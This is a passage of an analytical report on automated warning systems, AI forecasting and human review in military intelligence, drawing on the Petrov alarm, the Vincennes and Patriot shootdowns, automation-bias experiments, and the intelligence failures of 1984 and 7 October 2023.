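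In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim. It argued that the human scores come from one exercise in 2024, and that the AI systems have improved since while the human benchmark has stayed the same. The company has a commercial interest, but the point is fair, because the institute has to use a statistical estimate to bridge the gap between old human forecasts and new questions. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* added that the questions with known answers are mostly short-range ones from databases. Forecasting next week's share price from this week's is good practice in estimating uncertainty, but it doesn't involve working out anyone's secret plans.

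Dominus (2026) examined the market questions, which are closer to an analyst's work. Forecasters receive the current market price along with the question, so a system could match the crowd's judgement by copying the price. As of 11 August, 442 forecasters, human and machine, had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The best systems are therefore about as good as excellent human forecasters on these questions, but neither improves much on the market price.

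A warning officer often has no such price to start from, since few people bet on whether one brigade will cross a border, and those who know the answer are not supposed to bet. A system like Cassi could still search the officer's other reports in the same way. To test how well it reads them, an agency could give it and a group of analysts the same dated file of secret reports that no model has seen, all on a past crisis, and compare their probabilities with what the enemy did. The test should also include crises in which nothing happened, because otherwise a system that always predicted an attack would appear the most accurate.

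## How people respond to automated warnings

The effect of a program's judgment about an enemy depends on how people respond to it. In three incidents, people had a few minutes at most to judge what looked like an attack. A Soviet officer rejected a false warning of American missiles in 1983. The crew of an American cruiser misread accurate radar data in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, American crews accepted a computer's wrong labels and fired missiles at allied aircraft. These computers detected launches and tracked aircraft but did not model intentions. However, a label such as "missile attack" strongly implies hostile intent, so the people who read it faced much the same decision as an officer whose program rates an aircraft hostile.

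### A satellite warning with too few missiles

One night in late September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow whose computer searched satellite data for signs of American missile launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that shortly after midnight a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The system reported one missile and rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported several more, and a new warning read "MISSILE ATTACK".

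Petrov had learned that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the computer had reported only a handful. Neither telescopes nor radar had confirmed a launch. He also knew that the system had flaws, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, that the report was false. He was right. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that sunlight on the tops of clouds had caused a satellite to register a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

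The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm only if Petrov's training was right about how a war would start. Suppose that 1% of real attacks would begin with a handful of launches, while 90% of false alarms would show no more than that. A handful of launches would then be 90 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. But if half of real attacks would begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, it would be less than twice as likely. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon and so would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either.

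Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say he did. The alert went automatically to higher command centres, which had procedures for checking it, so Petrov's judgement was one check among several. False alarms were fairly common, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, although nobody can be sure how they would have behaved during a real alert. The details come largely from Petrov's own interviews, and when Peace Magazine told the story the Russian government had neither confirmed nor denied it.

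### An airliner that the crew thought was diving

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined data from its radar and other sensors. The radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing about 290 people.

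Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which is recorded in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and found that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off, inside its air corridor, while its transponder sent a civilian identification code. But the crew told Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter with a military code, and that it was losing height and gaining speed as it approached.

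The military code came from a separate device that queried transponders. The sailor in charge of identification had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device did not follow it automatically and kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The device had probably displayed a real signal from the wrong aircraft. Its design was partly responsible for the crew's mistake, and Fogarty recommended finding a way to make it follow the selected aircraft.

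The false report of a dive is harder to explain. A sailor who coordinated information on air contacts announced over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, though his own display showed it climbing. He repeated the report with growing urgency until he was yelling. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced that an F-14 is attacking will unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought that the sailor might have mistaken the range, which was falling, for the altitude.

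Other people's memories were wrong too. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet just before the missiles hit. The tapes show that it reached that height 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell into the sea. Several witnesses remembered the aircraft descending before it was hit, and the inquiry knew they were wrong because it had the recordings.

Captain Rogers's chief adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude in a few seconds on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report of a dive without looking. He said later that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he had found reliable. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, while also directing the battle with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots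 to bring the other to bear.

Some review did take place. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable when the aircraft appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Rogers also asked the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for his agreement to fire. Less agreed on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, but he had no live data link and had only the ship's reports to judge by.

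The crew of the Vincennes called the aircraft repeatedly on military and civilian distress frequencies and took its silence as a sign that it might be hostile. But the pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, and was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. An airliner, like an attacker, was therefore likely not to answer.

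The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged the aircraft harmless because of its course relative to his ship, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their technology was no better than that of Vincennes, but their ship was not in a gun battle and nobody aboard was shouting that the aircraft was diving.

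The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Crist's view of what moved Rogers is more persuasive, since a steady climb is typical of an airliner leaving an airport. Crowe also had a stake in the answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor.

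### Crews who trusted a wrong label

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight towards the battery. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

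The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong label partly to the system's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's designers had based the definition on the many types in use around the world, and it was so broad that a Tornado starting its descent fitted it. The RAF board of inquiry thought the definition should have been limited to the types Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because of a power fault that did not trigger a cockpit warning, so neither airman knew the aircraft was not identifying itself.

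The crew checked the label by querying the Tornado's transponder again, and they got no reply. But the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of the lack of a reply, so the same fault affected both the classification and the check. A second type of identification code might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have led them to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

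US Central Command put more weight on the transponder than the British board did. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command concluded that the transponder's failure had led the system to misidentify the aircraft, that the crew had followed the rules, and that nobody was negligent. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will fail again and a crew that fires whenever one does will kill more allies.

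Patriot crews also shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News dated the incidents to March and April 2003 and reported that another American pilot bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked his aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents. Before the two shootdowns, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

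The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators to trust its software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot wrongly destroyed two aircraft, or one in about 20,000 sorties, which is a very low error rate. But among the nine missiles and those two aircraft, almost one target in five was friendly. Forecasts of war have the same base-rate problem, but here the false alarms killed three people.

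Patriot crews fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A rule that made the crews wait for more evidence might have caused some of those engagements to fail.

### What experiments have measured

The incidents involved a few people under extreme pressure, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024).

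Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training.

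People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They changed them more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and then they followed the human slightly more than the AI. When the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more. This is weak support for the idea that people simply prefer a machine's advice to a person's.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it better. They measured familiarity (hearing or reading about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (using AI applications or programming). The table gives the estimated chance that a person would change their answer after getting advice from the AI.

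| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the theory, but most of the differences are small. The estimates at the top also depend on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. Changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In the practice rounds, people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

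For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, they estimated that the public group gave in to wrong AI advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, after allowing for practice scores, age, sex and views on AI.

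Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets volunteered from one course for a small bonus in their marks, and might have differed from the public before they arrived at West Point. They are also students who have not run an air-defence battery. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend similar tests with sergeants and with officers later in their careers. Earlier studies of American military samples, which they cite, found that respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about its proper use. These attitudes do not show what an officer would do with a minute to decide.

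The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. The cadets' reaction was still sensible, since outside the experiment a record of testing is usually some evidence of reliability. It would not have protected the Tornado, however, because Patriot had been tested extensively and its software was still poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

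The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The reported rates, about 45 per cent for both groups, are far above the rates for following wrong advice, but they are probably too high. AI advice came in four of the nine conditions, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should have received it about 1,560 times, which is close to the published total of 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the published total is 516. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, received matching advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

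Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The US Department of Defense inquiry contradicts this. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, course and code, but Crowe wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no identification to reject. They misread some of the data and did not look at the rest, so training them to trust Aegis more might not have helped unless it also taught them to check the data.

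The experiment did not test what people do when a program gives no warning. Researchers call a failure to act in that case an error of omission. For a warning office it may be the more dangerous error, because without an alarm to check, nothing prompts anyone to look for the attack the program has missed.

### What a reviewer needs

Delaying fire helps if new evidence arrives in the meantime and is used. The RAF board found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But when Rogers let the airliner come about ten miles closer than he had planned, nobody used the extra minutes to read its altitude. Requiring one person to confirm height and course before the captain could fire would have taken only seconds. Crowe similarly proposed that the captain's air-defence advisers should confirm important reports, especially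 those that arrive just before firing.

The reviewer also needs evidence that does not share the program's faults. Suppose a defence system tracks 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, detects every missile, and mislabels one aircraft in 1,000. It raises four false alarms for each correct one, so an alarm is right 20 per cent of the time. If a neighbouring radar station can recognise 95 per cent of the mislabelled aircraft as friendly, and never mistakes a missile for a friendly aircraft, the false alarms fall from four to 0.2 for each correct one, and the remaining alarms are right 83 per cent of the time. If the crew instead repeat a query to the failed transponders that caused the false alarms, the figure stays at 20 per cent. A second person's agreement also adds no evidence if both people are judging the same false report, as Rogers and his superior, Less, were.

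Training has to include the system's mistakes. Patriot crews had practised recognising threats in general, but not spotting false alarms or the particular threats that Iraq posed. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. Such practice is most important for systems that are usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. An operator who has never seen a system fail has little reason to look for failures, so instructors may have to simulate them.

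Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject a warning without being punished for it. Petrov was sure that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to an account posted by the National Security Archive. He reported a false alarm instead, and his superiors praised him but later reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed that the flaws he had exposed embarrassed senior officers. The people who accepted false reports of attacks fared better. Crist wrote a letter of censure to the adviser on Vincennes who had not checked the altitude, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Carlucci disciplined nobody and promised better displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

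Punishing crews who fire in good faith could make others hesitate when an attack is real. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A captain who wrongly dismisses a warning may lose his ship, so the case for refusing to act on one depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Petrov's superiors could wait for radar to confirm or rule out an attack, but Rogers believed he was about to be attacked by an aircraft that was nine miles away and covering more than five miles a minute.

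## When human analysts misjudge intentions

People misjudge enemies' intentions even without computers, which is the strongest objection to relying on human review. A reviewer who shares a mistaken belief about the enemy will approve a wrong conclusion or reject a correct one. In 1984, American analysts were confident that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack. In 2023, Israeli officers had Hamas's invasion plan but did not expect an invasion. Both groups had far more time to assess the enemy than the crew of the Vincennes did.

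### The American estimates of 1984

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies issued two Special National Intelligence Estimates, which were joint assessments of Soviet behaviour. The analysts concluded in both that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They attributed Soviet talk of war to propaganda.

The analysts wrote as if they knew much more about the leaders in Moscow than they did. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that in the May estimate they admitted to having inadequate information on the leaders' thinking, and that they had not been able to study in detail how Moscow read recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text they conceded that the leaders' fear might be genuine, but their main conclusion did not reflect this.

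Some of the analysts' reasoning was weak. They argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack during Able Archer because it had raised the readiness of only some air units. But they never said what a frightened Soviet Union would have done, and they assumed that units they had no information about had stayed at normal readiness. In August they found an ordinary explanation for nearly every unusual sign. For example, they attributed some new high-level command posts to a one-off exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended.

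The board also warned against mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as we do. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the board he had found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He was right about American intentions, but Soviet leaders did not know them as he did.

In June 1984 William Casey, the head of the CIA, sent Reagan a dissenting memorandum from the national warning staff. It listed measures that were expensive for Moscow, such as converting tractor factories to build tanks and no longer sending soldiers to help with the harvest. Casey argued that the expense made the Soviet concern look more genuine. The argument is good, although a government planning an attack might accept the same expense. The August estimate repeated the May conclusion anyway. The senior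 intelligence officer for warning objected to the draft, but under the rules he could not comment in the estimate itself.

The analysts may still have been right in a narrow sense, since they denied only that Soviet leaders saw an imminent danger. But the evidence did not justify their certainty, which was the board's main criticism. The board quoted an earlier panel of intelligence reviewers who had complained of an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting" and a bias towards expecting things to stay the same.

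### Two weights for each explanation

The board proposed that, on matters of national survival, analysts should set out each major explanation of the evidence and give it two weights, the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it. The table applies this to the board's three explanations, with invented numbers and harm measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
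|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American arms build-up | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 20% | 100 | 20 |

If analysts reported only the most likely explanation, the president would hear about propaganda but not about genuine fear, the explanation that matters most. Suppose NATO could remove the most realistic parts of its exercise at a loss of 4 on the same scale, and that this would halve the harm if the fear was genuine. The change would prevent an expected harm of 10, so it is worth making. It would remain so as long as the probability of genuine fear was above 8 per cent, since 0.08 × 100 ÷ 2 = 4. Analysts who put that probability at 15 and 40 per cent could therefore recommend the same precaution.

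Estimates of the harm a missed attack would do are guesses, and a high enough guess makes any fear worth acting on. Andropov's 1981 instructions to the KGB came close to this reasoning, because they gave a missed attack enormous weight however unlikely it was.

The method also depends on which explanations are listed, just as AI/ENCOA could rank only the enemy actions its designers had included. The board's three explanations leave out the possibility that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack first, which the August analysts had considered and rejected. Adding it would strengthen the case for raising American readiness, but raising readiness would be the most dangerous response if Soviet leaders were afraid. Officials therefore have to work out what harm each response could do under every explanation, including the ones they think unlikely.

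### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. According to Michigan Public (2025), an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that Israel had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018. The agency had not considered it a realistic threat.

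Israeli military intelligence obtained a more detailed version of Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and code-named it "Jericho Wall". *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times report by Bergman and Goldman, describes a document of about 40 pages that called for a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automated guns on the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. Hamas did all of this on 7 October 2023.

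The plan had no date, and a written plan is better evidence of what a group wants to be able to do than of what it has decided to do. Soon after receiving it, officers in the army's Gaza Division wrote that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. According to a longer version of the report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the officers called the plan a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there.

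That reading was defensible in 2022. Hamas was divided, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an Israeli news report on the army's inquiries. Raad Saad, who had drawn up the plan, opposed using it because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza, and he lost his post as a result. Hamas still came close to launching the attack at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and Israeli intelligence did not notice either time.

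By July 2023 there was better evidence. An analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned colleagues by email that Hamas had held a day-long exercise closely resembling the plan. The trainees had used the Quran quotation at the top of the plan. According to The Jerusalem Post, a colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative" and recommended waiting patiently. Several colleagues supported the analyst, and one recalled the surprise attack that began the 1973 war, which had also seemed imaginary beforehand.

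Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in the same unit, known publicly as "V", sent senior intelligence officers another warning. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, quotes V's statement that this was "no longer a plan only on paper" and a lieutenant colonel's response to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The New York Times calls the July analyst a veteran, while other accounts stress V's low rank, and these accounts do not make clear whether the two were the same person.

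### Why senior officers dismissed the warnings

Most senior officers believed that Hamas wanted calm and modest economic growth in Gaza, and that it was too weak for a large invasion. They interpreted each new report in light of these beliefs. An exercise that matched the plan could mean that Hamas was preparing to carry it out, but officers who were sure that Hamas did not want a war saw the training as a show or a sign of long-term ambition.

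The belief also limited what they prepared for. Ynet reports that the army's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack from Gaza had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The army later counted about 5,500 people crossing through 114 breaches, according to the news agency JNS.

Hanauer and Connell also blame organisational problems. Political leaders considered Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent than Gaza, so the agencies moved resources away from it. Military intelligence was rigidly hierarchical, gave dissenters no formal way to have their views considered, and undervalued the work of female analysts and border observers.

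As a result, people who could have acted on the plan did not know about it before the war. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said he learned of it only after the war had begun. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of operations had not been briefed on it either. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know that its core dated from 2018 or earlier. Knowing this would have given them reason to take the plan more seriously, because a group is less likely to spend five years refining a plan it never means to use.

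In the weeks before the attack, the army even set up "red teams" of human reviewers to challenge the prevailing assumption that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the assumption.

A later committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, surveyed 25 inquiries, the commentator Yaakov Lappin reported in November 2025. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. This conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, because the investigators knew which emails to look for. Judging the colonel fairly would also require knowing how many equally alarming reports had been false alarms.

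But he did not have to believe the analyst to act on her warning. An officer who put the chance of an invasion at only 5 per cent could have used the board's reasoning to justify more guards on the border. Israeli officials privately told the New York Times that significant reinforcements could have blunted the attack or even prevented it.

### The part played by technology

In July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general leading the army's investigation into its handling of the plan, said he had been shocked that serious people in some units believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* quotes him as saying that the army had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas.

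Numa's remarks establish that some units placed this kind of trust in software, but they do not identify a warning that the software missed or show that a program told anyone Hamas was deterred. The six causes that Turgeman's committee listed include failures of concept, intelligence and organisational culture, but not reliance on technology. In the best-documented cases, a person wrote a clear warning and another person rejected it. The officers who rejected these warnings were deferring to their own theory of Hamas, not to a machine, so this was not automation bias.

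Having fewer Arabic-speaking listeners may still have weakened the army's understanding of Hamas over the years, though the effect would be hard to trace to a single missed report. People and software could have worked together on the Quran quotation. A search program can match a quotation in a recorded exercise to one in a captured document faster than any listener, but a person has to understand why a match would matter.

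### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades measuring how often experts are wrong and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most forecasts were about whether something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay the same.

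On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that projected recent trends forward were more accurate, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Outcomes that experts considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but they still did worse than the best statistical models.

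The colonel's mistake looks much like the ones Tetlock found, but the simple rules would not have helped him. A rule that Hamas would keep behaving as it had the year before would have been right every day until 7 October 2023. Like the simplest VIEWS forecasts, it would have scored well on average but given no warning of the attack. Tetlock's experts also worked largely from public information on questions that ran for years, whereas the Unit 8200 analyst had the enemy's plan and a recording of its rehearsal. The experts did poorly on average, but Tetlock's later work on superforecasters showed large differences between people.

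### A program against military staffs

A closer comparison comes from RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), the DARPA programme behind the simulated street battles of 2005. Its software had three main parts. The first linked each enemy team's actions to likely emotions and goals, and compared them with the team's past behaviour. The second searched possible moves and countermoves to predict where the enemy would go and suggest a response. The third looked for deception.

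In the second experiment, a commander using the software scored an average of 75.5 over nine battles, against 72.3 for a commander with a human staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent, well short of the usual 95. The commander using the software also had to follow its general recommendations, so the scores reflected its advice as well as its predictions. The software and the staff mostly identified the same demoralised enemy teams, but the software found them 10 to 15 minutes sooner.

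In later experiments the players could no longer see the whole map, and at the start each side knew the positions of at most about a quarter of its opponents. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, measured how well the software and the staff guessed where the enemy was. The error was the radius at which circles drawn around all the estimated positions contained half of the enemy's actual positions.

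| | Software | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Error that 60% of estimates did not exceed | 76 m | 115 m |
| Share of estimates with an error of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

The measure leaves out the half of the enemy that the staff and the software each located worst, and Kott and Milks acknowledge that a stricter version could give a different result. The staff also updated their estimates only about every 15 minutes, while the software recorded positions every minute, so some of the staff's errors may reflect old estimates. The software's lead is large enough that it probably was better at this task, but finding hidden fighters is easier to score than predicting what their commander intends.

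The causes of the staffs' errors also matter when judging intentions. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) reports that staff members often fixed on a pattern they had learned and discounted evidence against it, so clever opponents who kept changing their tactics could mislead them badly. The Israeli officers who expected another small raid made the same kind of error.

Discussion did not reliably correct misjudgements. In RAID, staffs that conferred more had a less accurate picture of the battle, although confusing battles may have caused both the discussion and the errors. In an experiment from a related DARPA programme, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. Adding reviewers is therefore not enough if they discuss their way to agreement before each has made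 a judgement.

People can also misjudge how well a program accounts for the enemy's actions. CADET, an earlier planning tool, turned a commander's outline into a detailed battle plan. Kott and Ownby describe a blind test in which nine officers graded its plans at 4.2 out of 10 and those of human staffs at 4.4, an insignificant difference. The program did not look ahead or allow for deception, yet its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead.

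More recent tests have focused on planning one's own moves. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in a US Air Force experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI system's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of those made by people, who took about 19 minutes. This compares the best system with people in general, and the officer in charge told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison had many caveats. It also does not test whether people or machines could predict what an enemy would do.

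### Where human judgement helps

People are worse than programs at tracking many things at once. Players in the RAID experiments said the software did not forget or overlook any enemy team and was not distracted by single events. People also tend to combine many weak signs inconsistently and give too little weight to past frequencies. In these tasks, a reviewer who overrides the program on a hunch will probably make the result worse.

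The case for human judgement is stronger in new situations. A program trained on past raids from Gaza would have had no example of an invasion by thousands of people. The Unit 8200 analyst had none either, but she could compare the written plan with the exercise and work out what Hamas could do next. Human judgement still failed overall, because most officers with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. Her advantage came from close knowledge of one enemy.

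The evidence that people can spot deception is weaker than their reputation for it. In the first RAID experiments, the enemy players attempted nine feints, of which the software identified four and the human staff three. The difference is not statistically significant, and both missed more than half. In Gaza, Hamas used mass protests at the border fence as cover for planting explosives, yet the red teams that studied the protests concluded that Hamas did not want to escalate. Analysts can ask what the enemy wants them to believe, then look for evidence that would be expensive to fake. Casey's memorandum used Soviet tank factories as evidence of this kind.

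People also understand what events mean to those involved. A program that counts troops would only record that the army had stopped helping with the harvest, but someone who knows the Soviet Union can see that a government short of food would not give up that labour without a strong reason. A language model trained on enough history might now make the same connection. Either way, the observation has to reach the officer who can move the troops, and in Israel it did not.

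## Official rules on human review

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires the agencies the office oversees to assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when an unlikely event would have grave effects. An American analyst with the evidence that Israeli officers dismissed in 2023 could have cited this rule.

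That rule governs the analysis, the step at which someone works out what the enemy intends. Other rules govern the decision to use force or the weapon that delivers it. The checks made before authorising force are separate from a review of the analysis, so a commander can carry them out properly while relying on a wrong analysis. Suppose a program reports that the brigade in the invented case is about to cross the border, and a general orders a strike on it. The general can confirm that the target is lawful, that no civilians are nearby and that the missiles will hit the right vehicles, and still not discover that the brigade was on exercise.

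### Rules for the analysis

Directive 203 sets nine standards for intelligence reports. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate information from assumptions, and name signs that would change their judgement. They must also use fixed terms for likelihood, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

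Some programs would struggle to meet these rules. A fuzzy threat score of 0.783 cannot be placed on the likelihood scale because it is not a probability. An alarm from the invented war model means a 3.5 per cent chance of war, which counts as "almost no chance" even though it is about 17 times the usual risk. A careful analyst would have to report the increase as well as the term.

The directive does not mention AI, but it applies to finished reports regardless of who or what wrote them, so the CIA's report written without human participation had to meet the same standards. The directive does not explicitly require a person to check a report before release. Agencies must evaluate their reports regularly and deal with analysts' complaints about bias, but they can do both after the president has read a report.

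From October 2024, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* barred agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. It also classed using AI alone to produce finished analysis as "high-impact". Agencies that did this had to test the system in realistic conditions and train staff to guard against automation bias.

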